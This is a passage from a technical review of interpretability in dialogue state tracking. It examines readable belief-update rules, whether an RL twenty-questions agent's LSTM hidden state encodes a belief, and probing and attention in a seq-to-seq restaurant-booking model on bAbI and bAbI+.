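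The larger version has four more inputs and 220 products. It also carries a second number from turn to turn beside the belief. No label constrains this number, and Sun and colleagues write that "the exact meaning of its value is unknown." They kept it although it made no difference to accuracy on either dataset and improved only the squared distance on DSTC3, from .557 to .549.

Their comparison with an LSTM is a useful check on the idea that readable trackers must be less accurate. The LSTM had three layers of 100 units and the same inputs as the polynomial network, and it scored .736 on DSTC2 against .756. With only 2,118 dialogues to learn from, a large network may simply have had too little data. (Both scores rely on an improved language-understanding component, so they are not comparable with the Hybrid tracker's .745.)

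### Learning the update with four numbers

*Neural Belief Tracker* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) takes the opposite approach, using a learned network to interpret the caller's words and a hand-written rule to update the belief. For each possible value, the network estimates the probability y that the caller has just expressed it. The network represents related words as nearby vectors, so it can recognise "affordable" as a request for something cheap without a list of synonyms.

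The update rule was λy + (1 − λ)b_(t−1), where y is the network's estimate for the current turn, b_(t−1) is the previous belief state, and λ was tuned by hand. The tracker changed its answer only if some value reached .5. If λ were .5 and the network were 90% sure that a caller had just switched to Thai, Thai would get only .45 and the old answer would stay. Mrkšić and Vulić (2018) point out in *Fully Statistical Neural Belief Tracking* that the resulting "belief state" isn't a valid probability distribution. When they learned λ from data and dropped the threshold, joint goal accuracy fell to between .22 and .25. Someone reading the tracker's answer from the table would therefore also have needed to know the threshold rule.

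Mrkšić and Vulić replaced this with a learned update,

b_t = softmax(W_curr y_t + W_past b_(t−1)).

In the full version, each matrix has a separate weight for every pair of values. In the constrained version, each matrix has one weight on its diagonal and another everywhere else, for four in total. The diagonal weight applies to evidence for the value itself, and the other applies to evidence for the other values.

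Only two combinations of the four numbers affect the belief. Let α be the diagonal number of W_curr minus its off-diagonal number, and let β be the same difference for W_past. Terms that are the same for every value cancel in the softmax, as they do in LecTrack, and the log-odds between two values are

log(b_t(v) / b_t(v′)) = α(y_t(v) − y_t(v′)) + β(b_(t−1)(v) − b_(t−1)(v′)).

This description is even shorter than the Hybrid tracker's, because α and β are the same at every turn and no LSTM adjusts them. But the belief no longer stays the same when the caller says nothing about the slot. For example, if a slot has 93 possible answers, with Indian at .8, None at .2 and no new evidence, Indian rises to .97 when β is 10. When β is 4, it drops to .21, because the 91 other answers each get a small share. An engineer who knows α and β still has to do the calculation to predict whether an answer's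 probability will rise or fall.

On English dialogues from WOZ 2.0, a collection of 1,200 conversations, the constrained update got 84.8% of joint goals right, the hand-made rule 84.2% and the full matrices 82.1%, all with the better of two sets of word vectors. Mrkšić and Vulić attribute the full matrices' lower score to their inability to handle values missing from the training data. The constrained update is also easier to read than the full matrices. The network that supplies y is as hard to read as before, and in the version they used it applies 300 learned filters to each of three phrase lengths.

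In the tracker of Henderson and colleagues, a neural network computes a new score for every value at each turn. Its inputs are the readable belief p, the unlabelled memory m and, when it works from recognised words, about 3,500 features of the latest turn. Unlike the Hybrid tracker's rule, this network can raise the probability of a value that nobody has mentioned. If an operator changes p from Indian to Thai, m stays the same, and the network may use it to restore Indian. Each of their contest entries also averages 12 trackers, some with memories of different sizes, so there is no single m to study.

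### Numbered states without names

In all these trackers, the designers decided in advance what each row of the table stands for. Madan, Raghu and colleagues (2019) left that to training in *Unsupervised Learning of Interpretable Dialog Models*. After each turn, their Latent State Tracking Network is in one of K numbered states, where K is between 8 and 128. One part of the network predicts the next state from the previous one and the user's latest words, and another part generates a reply from the state alone. Training maximizes the probability of the replies in the data, without any labels for the states. In use, the network keeps a table of probabilities whose rows are these numbered states, rather than named values like Thai, and it replies from the most probable state.

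People have to work out each state's meaning afterwards from the replies it produces. In a model trained on conversations with an in-car assistant, state 14 produces the time or date of an appointment and state 20 produces weather reports. Madan and colleagues also grouped the users' words by the change of state that followed them, and gave the groups names such as "request_weather". Some states are hard to name. The most probable reply from state 22 is "setting navigation now", but the next two are about the weather. Several states produce "you are welcome", so different states can have the same meaning.

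Even if all the states were clear, they could not record a slot value like Thai, because Madan and colleagues replaced names in the data with placeholders before training. For example, "Japanese food" became "cuisine_0 food". There would also be too few states for the 93 × 7 × 5 = 3,255 combinations that the three DSTC2 slots allow.

Numbered states make a model easier to edit. In a 2020 version of the paper, Madan and colleagues turned the trained network into a flow chart with replies at the nodes and groups of user requests on the arrows. One state covered both "I'll turn off the lights for you" and the same sentence about the wipers, so the system would always offer the more probable reply. A person split that state in two, made similar repairs elsewhere and merged arrows that meant the same thing. After these edits, the number of replies that an annotator judged suitable rose from 31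 to 43 out of 50 for one of the in-car assistants, but only from 45 to 46 for a weather assistant. The samples are small and each reply got a single rating, but few other papers on readable trackers report using the readability to improve the system.

### Kinds of transparency

"Transparent", "interpretable" and "easily introspected" can mean different things. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning method, for example whether training provably reaches a single solution. Lipton puts explanations added after training in a separate category, because they can be useful without showing how the model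 works.

Here is how the trackers fare by these definitions:

| Tracker | Simulatable | Decomposable | Algorithmically transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid tracker | Update rule only | Table and rates, but not the LSTM | No |
| Recurrent polynomial network | With patience, for 56 products | Mostly, except the extra number | No |
| Mrkšić and Vulić, four numbers | Update only | Update, but not the word-reading network | No |
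| Henderson and colleagues | No | Belief p, but not memory m | No |
| Latent State Tracking Network | No | No, since people name the states afterwards | No |

Some of these entries are debatable. Lipton notes that a model's size and the computation needed for one prediction can differ greatly. The Hybrid tracker's food table has 93 rows, but a turn that mentions only Thai requires just a few multiplications. Lipton also warns that the weights of a simple model can be fragile, since the weight on one input may change sign when the model gains another input. The same could happen to the polynomial network's coefficients, because many of its products overlap.

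The last column is the same for all five trackers because their training methods can produce different parameters from one run to the next. Henderson and colleagues found that results varied widely between repeated runs, and Vodolán and colleagues exploited such differences. Retraining one of these trackers on new calls may change its parameters, even if the rows of its table keep their meanings.

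Later papers have changed the definitions. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines algorithmic transparency as a requirement that the calculation from input to output be open to scrutiny. With published weights, a Hybrid tracker could meet this requirement, but so could almost any neural network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey, treats every simulatable model as also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions, because a person can carry out the four-number update by hand even though retraining isn't guaranteed to produce the same four numbers.

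Lipton asks anyone who calls a model interpretable to say which meaning of the word they intend. Vodolán and colleagues don't, though their argument, which rests on two parameters, fits a claim that the update rule is decomposable. Sun and colleagues base their claim on how closely the polynomial resembles hand-written rules, but Lipton points out that a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a small neural network. Neither group tested its claim on people. One could do so directly by giving engineers the tables and parameters from a set of failed calls and measuring how often they find the faulty component.

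## A twenty-questions agent trained by reinforcement learning (2016)

Most of the trackers so far learned from labels that gave the user's slot values. A dialogue agent can also learn by trial and error from a score for how each conversation turns out, without being told to track slots. Zhao and Eskenazi (2016), in *Towards End-to-End Learning for Dialog State Tracking and Management*, trained an LSTM this way to play twenty questions. They examined its hidden state and concluded that it approximates a belief state. Their two tests show that the state carries information about the course of the game, but a state could do well on both without containing any of the user's answers.

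### Famous people as a slot-filling task

A simulated user picks one of 100 famous people, and the agent has to find out who it is. The agent can choose from 31 yes/no questions, such as whether the person is male, has a PhD or was born in the USA. Zhao and Eskenazi treat each question as a slot with three possible values: yes, no and unknown. The simulator answers truthfully in ordinary language, using about 1,200 phrases from a collection of human conversations.

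The agent gets 30 points for naming the right person, loses 5 for each wrong guess, and loses 30 if it fails. It fails after ten guesses or 100 steps, or when the information it has recorded no longer matches anyone.

The agent keeps those notes outside the network, as a list of the 31 slots. After each reply, it writes yes, no or unknown into the slot for the latest question. A database then finds the people who match the list, and the agent guesses from among them. At each step, the 256-unit LSTM receives the user's words, the agent's latest action and the number of matches, but not the list.

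Several small networks take the LSTM's output h_t and estimate a Q-value for every available action. An action's Q-value is the expected total reward from taking it now and playing well afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less. The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value.

Zhao and Eskenazi trained two versions of the agent. The first, RL, learned only from rewards, including small bonuses for narrowing down the matches. The second, Hybrid-RL, also used slot labels, earning an extra point whenever it wrote the correct value. RL won 85.6% of its games and Hybrid-RL won 90.5%, compared with 68.5% for a baseline whose tracker and question-asking policy were trained separately.

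The RL version recorded answers cautiously. When the true answer was no, it recorded "no" only 51% of the time, and only 21% of its "unknown" entries were correct. Zhao and Eskenazi explain that confusing yes with no can lose the game, so "unknown" is the safer entry. An agent could therefore be 80% sure of a no and still record "unknown". Unlike LecTrack's outputs, which are meant as probabilities, this agent's outputs are expected points, so we must look in h_t for any belief it has.

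### Why a belief state is enough

Twenty questions is an example of a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem in which an agent acts without seeing the full state of the world. Write s for the hidden state, a for an action and o for what the agent observes next. The belief b_t(s) is the probability of s given everything the agent has done and observed so far. Bayes' rule updates it:

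b_(t+1)(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) b_t(s).

The secret person never changes during a game, so the rule becomes simpler:

b_(t+1)(person) ∝ P(reply | person, question) × b_t(person).

Suppose two men and two women remain, each with probability .25. The agent asks whether the person is male, and the user gives a vague reply that is four times as common when the answer is yes as when it is no. The men now have probability .4 each and the women .1 each.

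If the agent guesses one of the men, its expected immediate reward is .4 × 30 − .6 × 5 = 9 points. This calculation uses the belief and nothing else about the past. The chance of each reply to the next question also depends only on the belief, and so does the belief that will follow that reply. Two games that reach the same belief through different questions therefore offer the same prospects, whatever the agent plans to do. An agent that remembers the belief and forgets everything else loses nothing, a result that Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, trace to Åström in 1965. (Strictly, s must also include the number of guesses and steps so far, because they determine when the game ends.)

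In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) point out that Bayes' rule updates a belief in the same form as a recurrent network updates its hidden state, with the latest action and observation as the input. This is a reason to expect the LSTM's hidden state to encode a belief.

The network should also have enough capacity to store the belief. In logarithms, each person's score after a reply is the old score plus log P(reply | person, question), so a hundred running totals would represent the belief, ignoring the simulator's 5% chance of treating an attribute as unknown. More generally, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* that a linear recurrent network can reproduce the logarithms of the exact beliefs whenever the environment's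 hidden state changes deterministically, of which a secret that never changes is the simplest case.

But their theorem establishes only what a network can represent, and training may find something else. A belief state is sufficient for good play but not necessary. A complete transcript of the game would also be sufficient, and the network would represent it quite differently.

The agent may also not need to represent the full belief. Leeftink and colleagues argue that in continuous control problems, such as walking robots, a hidden state needs only the part of the belief that the best action depends on. In twenty questions, the database finds the matching people and returns their number to the LSTM, so the LSTM can choose a good time to guess without representing who the person might be. It still needs to track which questions are worth asking.

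### Guess counts and nearest neighbours

Zhao and Eskenazi examined copies of Hybrid-RL saved after 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000 training steps. They had each copy play by always taking its highest-scoring action and recorded 10,000 samples from each.

They first fitted a linear regression from h_t to the number of guesses the agent had already made, using 80% of the samples, and tested it on the rest. The r², the share of the variance in the guess count that the regression explains, was .05 for the earliest copy, .51 for the next and .77 for the last.

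They then checked whether similar hidden states came from similar points in the game. For each sample, they found the five other samples whose hidden states were closest by cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. They compared the true slot values of the sample with those of its neighbours, where a slot could be yes, no, unknown or not yet asked. For slot k, the rate of disagreement is

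p_diff(k) = mean over samples i of (1/5) Σ_n 1[s_n(k) ≠ s_i(k)].

Here s_i(k) is the true value of the slot in sample i, n runs over the five neighbours, and 1[...] equals 1 if the two values differ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the user has said the person is male. Three neighbours have yes in that slot, one has no, and one comes from a game where the agent has not asked. The disagreement is then 2/5, or 0.4. Averaging over all samples gives p_diff for the slot. Disagreement fell during training, and Zhao and Eskenazi write that this "confirms our assumption that the LSTM output is an approximation of the belief state."

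Unlike a trained probe, the neighbour test has no weights to fit, so it cannot compute the slot values itself. But it treats every direction of the state equally, so a slot value stored in a direction with little variation could have almost no influence on which states count as neighbours, even if a linear probe could decode it easily.

### What else could produce these results

The falling disagreement could come from the order of the questions. Suppose the hidden state records only how many questions the agent has asked. If the agent asks at random early in training, then after ten questions two games will disagree on a given slot about 49% of the time (assuming yes and no are equally likely), mostly because one game has covered that question and the other hasn't. If the agent later settles on a fixed order, then after ten questions all games agree on the 21 slots that are still empty and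 disagree half the time on the other ten. The average disagreement drops to 16%, although the state contains none of the answers.

A trained agent probably adapts its questions to the answers, so the real case should be less extreme. Zhao and Eskenazi do not report how much the order of the questions varied. Comparing each sample's neighbours with random samples from the same turn of other games would have shown how much of the agreement came from the answers.

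Some of the neighbours may come from the same game as the sample, since the paper does not mention excluding them. If the agent asks a new question every turn, the two turns before a sample and the three after it differ from it in only nine of 155 slot comparisons, or 6%. The regression has a similar weakness, because Zhao and Eskenazi do not say that its training and test samples came from different games. Games averaged about 19 turns, so 10,000 samples represent roughly 500 games.

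The guess count is also an odd thing to look for in a belief state. It matters for good play, because the tenth wrong guess ends the game, but it isn't a slot value, and the LSTM can count guesses from the agent's own actions, which it receives as input, without inferring anything from the user. The rise in r² is hard to interpret because each copy of the agent played its own games. A regression with an average squared error of 1 would have an r² of .05 if the guess counts had a variance of 1.05, and .77 if they had a variance of 4.35. If the later copies varied more in how often they guessed, r² could have risen without any improvement in the hidden state.

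Inspecting only Hybrid-RL also limits the conclusion, because its training rewarded correct slot values. The results therefore cannot show that an agent learns to track slots from success and failure alone. However, each label concerned only the latest answer, and the labels did not directly reward the LSTM for remembering that answer ten turns later. Inspecting the RL version as well would have shown whether success and failure are enough.

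Neither test measures uncertainty, which distinguishes a belief state from a list of answers. If the user gives a vague reply, one hidden state might represent a 60% chance of yes and another a 99% chance. The neighbour test compares only the true answers, so it treats these two states alike.

It can even count against a perfect belief. Suppose every artist in the database was born before 1950. Once the agent knows that the person is an artist, asking whether they were born before 1950 adds no information, so the probabilities of the 100 people stay the same. The birth-date entry in the true slot vector still changes from "not yet asked" to "yes", so the states before and after the question would count as disagreeing even though their beliefs are identical.

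The exact belief after each turn would have been a better comparison. The simulator could have calculated this because it contains all 100 people and the frequency of every reply. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) does this with its simulators, listing every possible hidden target and computing the exact probabilities before each step.

### Hidden states compared with exact beliefs

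Lambrechts and colleagues made such a comparison for networks trained by recurrent Q-learning, the same general method used to train the twenty-questions agent. They gave the networks no labels for the hidden state. In one task, the T-Maze, a sign at the start of a corridor shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end, 50 or 100 steps away. The maze has few enough states to compute the exact belief b with Bayes' rule.

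They then estimated the mutual information between h and b,

I(h; b) = E[log₂ (p(h, b) / (p(h) p(b)))],

which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. It is zero if they are unrelated. Their estimator is itself a neural network and gives a lower bound.

With a corridor of 50 steps, the agent has 102 states to distinguish, so its information about the belief can be at most log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. This information rose during training to about 6.5 bits in the best networks, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. In a harder version, the agent moved in a random direction 30% of the time, so even the exact belief was uncertain. The best agents there had at least 4.5 bits. In all these mazes, LSTMs earned lower rewards and had less information about the belief than most other recurrent networks.

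These results fill several gaps in the twenty-questions study, because the comparison is with exact beliefs, some of those beliefs are uncertain, and the networks learned from rewards alone. But mutual information doesn't show whether a person could read the state. A network that stored its entire history in scrambled form would score the maximum, because the belief can be computed from the history. The total also doesn't show which part of the belief the network encodes. The agent's position in the corridor accounts for 5.67 of the 6.67 bits, so a network could score well above 5 without encoding anything about the treasure.

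Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. As a GRU learned, its state carried more information about the belief over the variables that affected the reward and less about the belief over those that didn't. A dialogue agent might do the same with slots. If nearly every Thai restaurant in its database were cheap, an agent trained only to make successful bookings would gain little from storing the caller's request for a cheap one.

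Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, tested whether exact beliefs can be read linearly from a recurrent network's hidden states. They trained GRUs with 50 units to predict reward in a simulated animal experiment, where an odour signalled a drink that arrived after a variable delay. In one version, 10% of the drinks never came, so it was uncertain during the wait whether a drink would arrive. A linear readout of the 25-entry belief, tested on separate sessions, explained 67% of the belief's variance in that version and 61% when the drink always came.

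Untrained networks with random weights scored 41% and 38%. More than half of the readable belief was therefore present before training, because even random recurrent networks keep traces of their recent inputs. Zhao and Eskenazi had no untrained network for comparison, though the r² of .05 at 20,000 steps suggests that the guess count, at least, had to be learned.

Hennig and colleagues also found that networks with only two units predicted reward accurately, although their states resembled the beliefs much less. A network can therefore predict reward well without a belief state, so a high win rate at twenty questions is weak evidence of what the LSTM stores.

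A state that contains the belief may also contain much other information. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* that the coin tosses heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads justify the same belief about a coin, but an LSTM may end in a different state after each. They therefore trained mappings in both directions between LSTM states and exact Bayesian states. They also fed the mapped states to each system's output function and checked whether its predictions or choices stayed the same.

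The trained LSTMs behaved almost exactly like ideal Bayesian agents. Their states mapped well onto the Bayesian states, but mapping Bayesian states back onto LSTM states sometimes changed the LSTM's outputs noticeably. Mikulik and colleagues think the LSTMs kept distinctions that the Bayesian states leave out. In the tasks where the agent chose between two slot machines, the LSTMs had 256 units, as in the twenty-questions agent. The states of untrained networks in these tasks often mapped onto the Bayesian states about as well as those of trained ones.

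In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) applied the same two-way test to more tasks. In one, an agent must choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and can give up some reward to listen first. Agents trained only on reward played almost perfectly in the easier versions, but the exact beliefs did not map well onto their recurrent states. Kuo and colleagues then trained agents to predict the next observation and reward through a narrow layer, and this layer came much closer to the exact beliefs. The predictive agents also did better when conditions changed. When agents trained with 70% reliable hearing were tested with 80%, the predictive agents averaged −16 points and the reward-only agents −26.

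*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) notes that a recurrent network that predicts its inputs as well as possible must keep everything from the past that bears on the future. An agent trained on reward can drop whatever does not affect its score. Adding prediction should therefore help, because a twenty-questions agent that also had to predict the user's next reply would need to remember much more about the person.

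The reverse mapping comes closest to showing that a network uses its belief, because it replaces the network's state with one built from the belief alone and checks the output. Changing only part of the state gives a more specific test. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes such changes to the cell state of a recurrent game-playing agent and compares the plans a probe decodes with and without them. For the twenty-questions agent, a researcher could shift the LSTM's state from "male" to "female" mid-game, leaving the written list unchanged, and see whether the agent's next questions change.

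## A restaurant-booking model probed word by word (2018)

*Analysing the potential of seq-to-seq models for incremental interpretation* (Hupkes, Bouwmeester and Fernández, 2018) describes a dialogue model that gets almost every booking right even though its latest hidden state contains little information about what the caller asked for. Zhao and Eskenazi had compared their agent's hidden states with one another, whereas Hupkes and colleagues trained a probe for each slot and applied it after every word of the conversation. The probes did badly, but the same model could usually produce the caller's correct requirements when prompted partway through. Both results can hold because the model uses attention to draw on its hidden states for earlier words.

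### Booking a table

The model learned from bAbI, a set of computer-generated conversations about restaurant reservations that *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Bordes, Boureau and Weston, 2016) introduced. In the simplest bAbI task, the system needs a cuisine, a location, a party size and a price range. The user's opening request gives zero to four of these. The system asks for the rest in a fixed order and then issues an API call, a command that searches a restaurant database, with the four values as its arguments (for example British, Madrid, six, cheap). The turns have no slot labels, so a model is trained to keep track of a value such as "Madrid" only through the final API call.

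The 1,000 training dialogues have a vocabulary of just 86 words. They use five cuisines, five locations, three price ranges and four party sizes, which makes 300 possible calls. Bordes and colleagues never used the same request in both a training and a test dialogue, so a model must produce a new combination of values to get a test call right.

Real people talk less tidily than bAbI's simulated users, so Shalyminov, Eshghi and Lemon (2017), in *Challenging Neural Dialogue Models with Natural Data*, made a second version, bAbI+, by inserting hesitations ("we will be uhm eight"), restarts (the user begins the sentence again) and corrections ("with indian food no sorry with spanish food"). They put hesitations in about 40% of user turns, corrections in 21% and restarts in 5%. (Hupkes and colleagues give the same percentages but attach them to different phenomena, apparently by mistake.) Corrections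 are the hardest of the three because the turn contains two values for one slot and only the later one counts.

Shalyminov and colleagues tested a memory network, a model that stores each earlier utterance separately and uses attention to weigh them. It got every API call right on bAbI but only 53% on bAbI+, even after training on bAbI+ dialogues. When trained on 100,000 dialogues instead of 1,000, it reached 80.5%. A parser with a hand-written grammar got 100% on both versions, so the added disfluencies do not make the requests ambiguous.

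### The same network with and without attention

Hupkes and colleagues used an encoder-decoder made of two recurrent networks. The encoder has 500 hidden units and reads the dialogue so far one word at a time, producing the states h_1 to h_T. The decoder then generates the system's next utterance, also one word at a time. In the version without attention, the decoder receives information about the dialogue only through the encoder's last state, h_T.

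In the version with attention, the decoder also receives a weighted average of all the encoder's states before it writes each word. For output word i, this average is

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j, with α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik),

where e_ij scores how well the encoder state h_j matches the decoder's current state. The weights α_ij add up to 1, so if one of them is close to 1, c_i is almost a copy of a single encoder state. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, proposed this mechanism for translation. They argued that it would relieve the encoder of having to squeeze a whole sentence into one vector, because the information could stay spread over many states until the decoder needed it.

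Attention made an enormous difference to the booking calls:

| Version | Trained on | Tested on | Calls fully right | Words in calls right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With attention | bAbI | bAbI | 100% | 100% |
| With attention | bAbI+ | bAbI+ | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| With attention | bAbI | bAbI+ | 50.4% | 90.1% |
| Without attention | bAbI | bAbI | 0.02% | 66.4% |
| Without attention | bAbI+ | bAbI+ | 0.2% | 80.6% |

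The decoder scored 98.7% and the memory network 53%, even though the decoder had to write the call and the memory network only had to pick it from a list. Both versions of the decoder produced the system's other utterances perfectly when the training and test data were of the same kind. Those utterances contain no slot values, so the version without attention had learned how the conversation proceeds and failed only at filling in the call.

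### Probing the encoder after every word

Hupkes and colleagues tested whether slot values could be read from the encoder states of the attention model trained on bAbI+. They labelled each word of the dialogues with the slot values the user had given so far. In "with indian food no sorry with spanish food", the cuisine label becomes Indian at "indian" and changes to Spanish at "spanish". They then trained a separate probe for each slot to predict its label at each word from the encoder's state at that word.

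| Slot | Probe accuracy | Options listed by Hupkes and colleagues | Options in the dialogues | Blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuisine | 31.3% | 10 | 5 | 20% |
| Location | 25.9% | 10 | 5 | 20% |
| Price range | 57.3% | 3 | 3 | 33% |
| Party size | 43.0% | 4 | 4 | 25% |

The restaurant database has ten cuisines and ten locations, but Bordes and colleagues split both lists in half and used only one half for the standard dialogues. Hupkes and colleagues also mention 300 possible calls, which is the right number for five of each. The 25.9% for location would be more than twice the chance level with ten options, but it is only slightly above the 20% chance level with five. Hupkes and colleagues don't report a baseline for blind guessing or any less obvious baseline.

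Each score averages accuracy over many positions in the dialogue, which can hide a sharp decline. For example, a cuisine probe that was always right for the first five words after the user named a cuisine, and then guessed with 20% accuracy for the next thirty, would average 31%. Hupkes and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against the number of words since the user named the cuisine, location, price or party size. The curves show that the encoder keeps traces of a value for a few words and then rapidly loses them.

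Accuracy can also fall because the encoder changes how it stores the value, as the LSTM of Giulianelli and colleagues did with singular and plural. A single probe trained on all positions could fit the early form and miss the later one. Hupkes and colleagues tested this by training new probes that began predicting a few words after the mention, so the early form could not influence them, but accuracy did not increase.

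This makes it unlikely that the encoder converts each value into a single stable form that such a probe can read. The form could still keep changing as the dialogue goes on, which training one probe for each distance from the mention would detect. The encoder could also store the values in a form too complicated for a simple probe, as the small GRUs of Csordás and colleagues did with their sequences.

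### Prompting the decoder for a call

Hupkes and colleagues also obtained the model's current interpretation without training a probe. Before every call in the data, the system says it will look for some options and the user stays silent. They added these two turns after each user utterance, which prompted the decoder to write a call early. If a user has asked for Italian food in London but hasn't mentioned the party size or the price, the decoder still has to fill all four positions, but they scored only Italian and London.

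By this measure, the bAbI+ model was right 99.8% of the time on bAbI+ dialogues. But the trick produced a call in only 86% of cases. In the other 14%, the decoder wrote a different sentence, and Hupkes and colleagues left those cases out. Counting them as failures would lower the score to about 86%. That would probably be too harsh, since asking for the missing party size is a sensible response to a premature prompt, but nobody knows whether the decoder would have given the right values in those dialogues. When the same model processed plain bAbI dialogues, the trick produced a call only 54% of the time, though all of those calls were right.

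As a readout of beliefs, a prompted call has some limitations. A call has no way to express None, so the values it gives for party size and price in the example are guesses that look the same as real answers. It also gives one value per slot instead of a distribution. The decoder does compute a probability for every word it might write, and multiplying these along the call gives

P(call) = P(cuisine) × P(location | cuisine) × P(size | cuisine, location) × P(price | cuisine, location, size),

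where every term also depends on the dialogue and the added turns. Summing over the other slots would give a belief for each slot separately. One could then check whether the decoder spreads its probability over all four party sizes when the user has not mentioned one. Hupkes and colleagues report only the calls themselves.

### Values that stay at their mentions

A probe gets only one state, h_t, while the decoder that writes the prompted calls gets h_t and, through attention, every state before it. Suppose a user says "Indian" at word 12 and the system issues its call at word 50. If h_12 contains the cuisine and h_50 does not, a probe on h_50 fails. The decoder can still retrieve the cuisine by putting most of its attention weight on h_12, which makes c_i close to h_12.

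The attention weights fit this account. Hupkes and colleagues averaged them over the test calls and found that the bAbI+ model did not attend noticeably to words such as "hello", "a" and "in" while it wrote the arguments, whereas the model trained on plain bAbI often did. The weights also showed the bAbI model's mistakes. In one dialogue the user asked for a table "for six oh no eight" and then changed a moderate price range to a cheap one. The bAbI model attended to "six" and wrongly wrote six, but it attended to "cheap" and got the price right. On dialogues with hesitations and restarts but no corrections, the bAbI model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

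Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, worked out why training might lead to such an arrangement. They trained recurrent encoder-decoders to translate sequences one symbol at a time, for instance from letters to their positions in the alphabet, and split each encoder state into three parts:

h_t = μ_t + χ_x + Δh_t.

Here μ_t is the average state at position t, χ_x is the average contribution of the current word x, and Δh_t is the remainder, including any memory of earlier words. In networks with attention, Δh_t was negligible, so each state recorded little more than a position and a word, and the decoder used the position to find the word. Δh_t was much larger in networks without attention, because their states had to carry everything the decoder needed from earlier steps.

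A booking is more complicated than this, because the model has to choose between "six" and "eight". An encoder that reads from left to right computes its state at "six" before the correction arrives, so the decoder needs some other cue that the six was withdrawn. On bAbI+, the later of two mentions is always right, so the decoder could choose correctly by preferring the later one if each state recorded its position. Phrases like "oh no" matter little, since accuracy dropped only from 100% to 97% when Hupkes and colleagues removed them from the test dialogues.

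Hupkes and colleagues also trained probes to detect the parts of a correction from the encoder's states. The probe for the replacement ("eight") found 93.5% of the replacement words, but only 21.3% of the words it flagged were replacements. The precision was 15.0% for the withdrawn value ("six") and 37.3% for the phrase between the two. The researchers conclude that the model has no explicit representation of how corrections are built. But precision depends heavily on how rare the target is. If 2% of all words were replacements, a probe with the replacement probe's scores would still correctly reject 93% of the other words. Some false alarms for the middle phrase may come from "uhm", which also occurs in ordinary hesitations.

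The evidence that each value stays in the hidden state at the word that mentions it is good but indirect. The decoder may get some of its information from the encoder's last state, and attention weights alone don't show how much. Hupkes and colleagues did not alter any states. A more direct test would replace the state at "Indian" with one from a dialogue where the user says "Spanish", leave all the other states alone, and see whether the call changes to Spanish.

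### Could a single state have carried the values?

A state of 500 numbers is more than large enough to hold a booking. Choosing one of 300 calls takes log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits, and a code with one number for each possible value would need 5 + 5 + 3 + 4 = 17 numbers. *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) reports that all the recurrent architectures in its experiments could reconstruct an earlier input if each layer had at least as many hidden units as the input had dimensions. LecTrack carried food values from word to word with 100 cells and no attention, though it was trained on slot labels.

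The version without attention passed a good deal of slot information through the last state alone, despite its near-zero scores for getting whole calls right. Since almost no call had all four values right, the average can't have been more than about three out of four, or 75%. The reported word score of 80.6% is higher, so it must include words that are the same in every call. If it counts the command at the start and a marker at the end, then 80.6% of six words is about 4.8, which leaves about 2.8 correct values per call, compared with about one from blind guessing.

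The model gets 2.8 of the four values right on average but almost never gets all four, which is odd. If errors in different slots were independent and equally common, about a quarter of the calls would be fully right. But if the decoder had learned to produce only the calls it saw in training, it could never get a test call fully right, because every test call is a new combination. It could still often get three values right, because each call has 13 neighbours that differ from it in one value (four in cuisine, four in location, three in party size and two in price), and some of those would be in the training data. This would produce very nearly the observed pattern.

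Hupkes and colleagues take the failure as a sign that the task requires a form of memory the plain encoder-decoder lacks. But if the decoder was repeating calls from training, the failure came at least partly from trouble recombining the values. Probing the last state of the version without attention could separate these explanations. If a probe recovered Indian in dialogues where the decoder wrote Spanish, the state would have carried the value and the decoder would have failed to use it. Hupkes and colleagues probed only the version with attention, so they couldn't separate the explanations or show that attention was why its encoder kept so little.

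A year later, Ulmer, Hupkes and Bruni (2019), two of them from the same Amsterdam group, compared the two designs on a different task. For *Assessing incrementality in sequence-to-sequence models*, they trained 15 LSTM encoder-decoders with attention and 15 without to turn commands such as "jump thrice and look" into sequences of actions. They used probes to identify earlier words from later encoder states. The probes did about equally well on both designs, whereas they would be expected to do worse on the models with attention if attention made encoders forgetful. The inputs averaged 6.8 words, compared with about 38 from the user alone in a bAbI+ dialogue, and Ulmer and colleagues suspect they were too short to reveal a difference.

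They did find a difference in how the encoders updated their states. They compared each new state with the states the network would have reached from the current word alone and from its previous state alone. Both designs favoured the previous state, but the encoders with attention gave more weight to the current word than those without it. Aitken and colleagues found a stronger version of this difference.

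### Recurrent states beside attention in newer language models

Several recent language models combine attention layers, which keep a separate record of every earlier word, with recurrent layers, which compress the past into a fixed-size state. Researchers have intervened on these hybrid models in ways that nobody tried on the booking model. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, hid a fact in a long text and switched off the attention layers while three such models wrote their answers. All three scored 0% at retrieving the fact.

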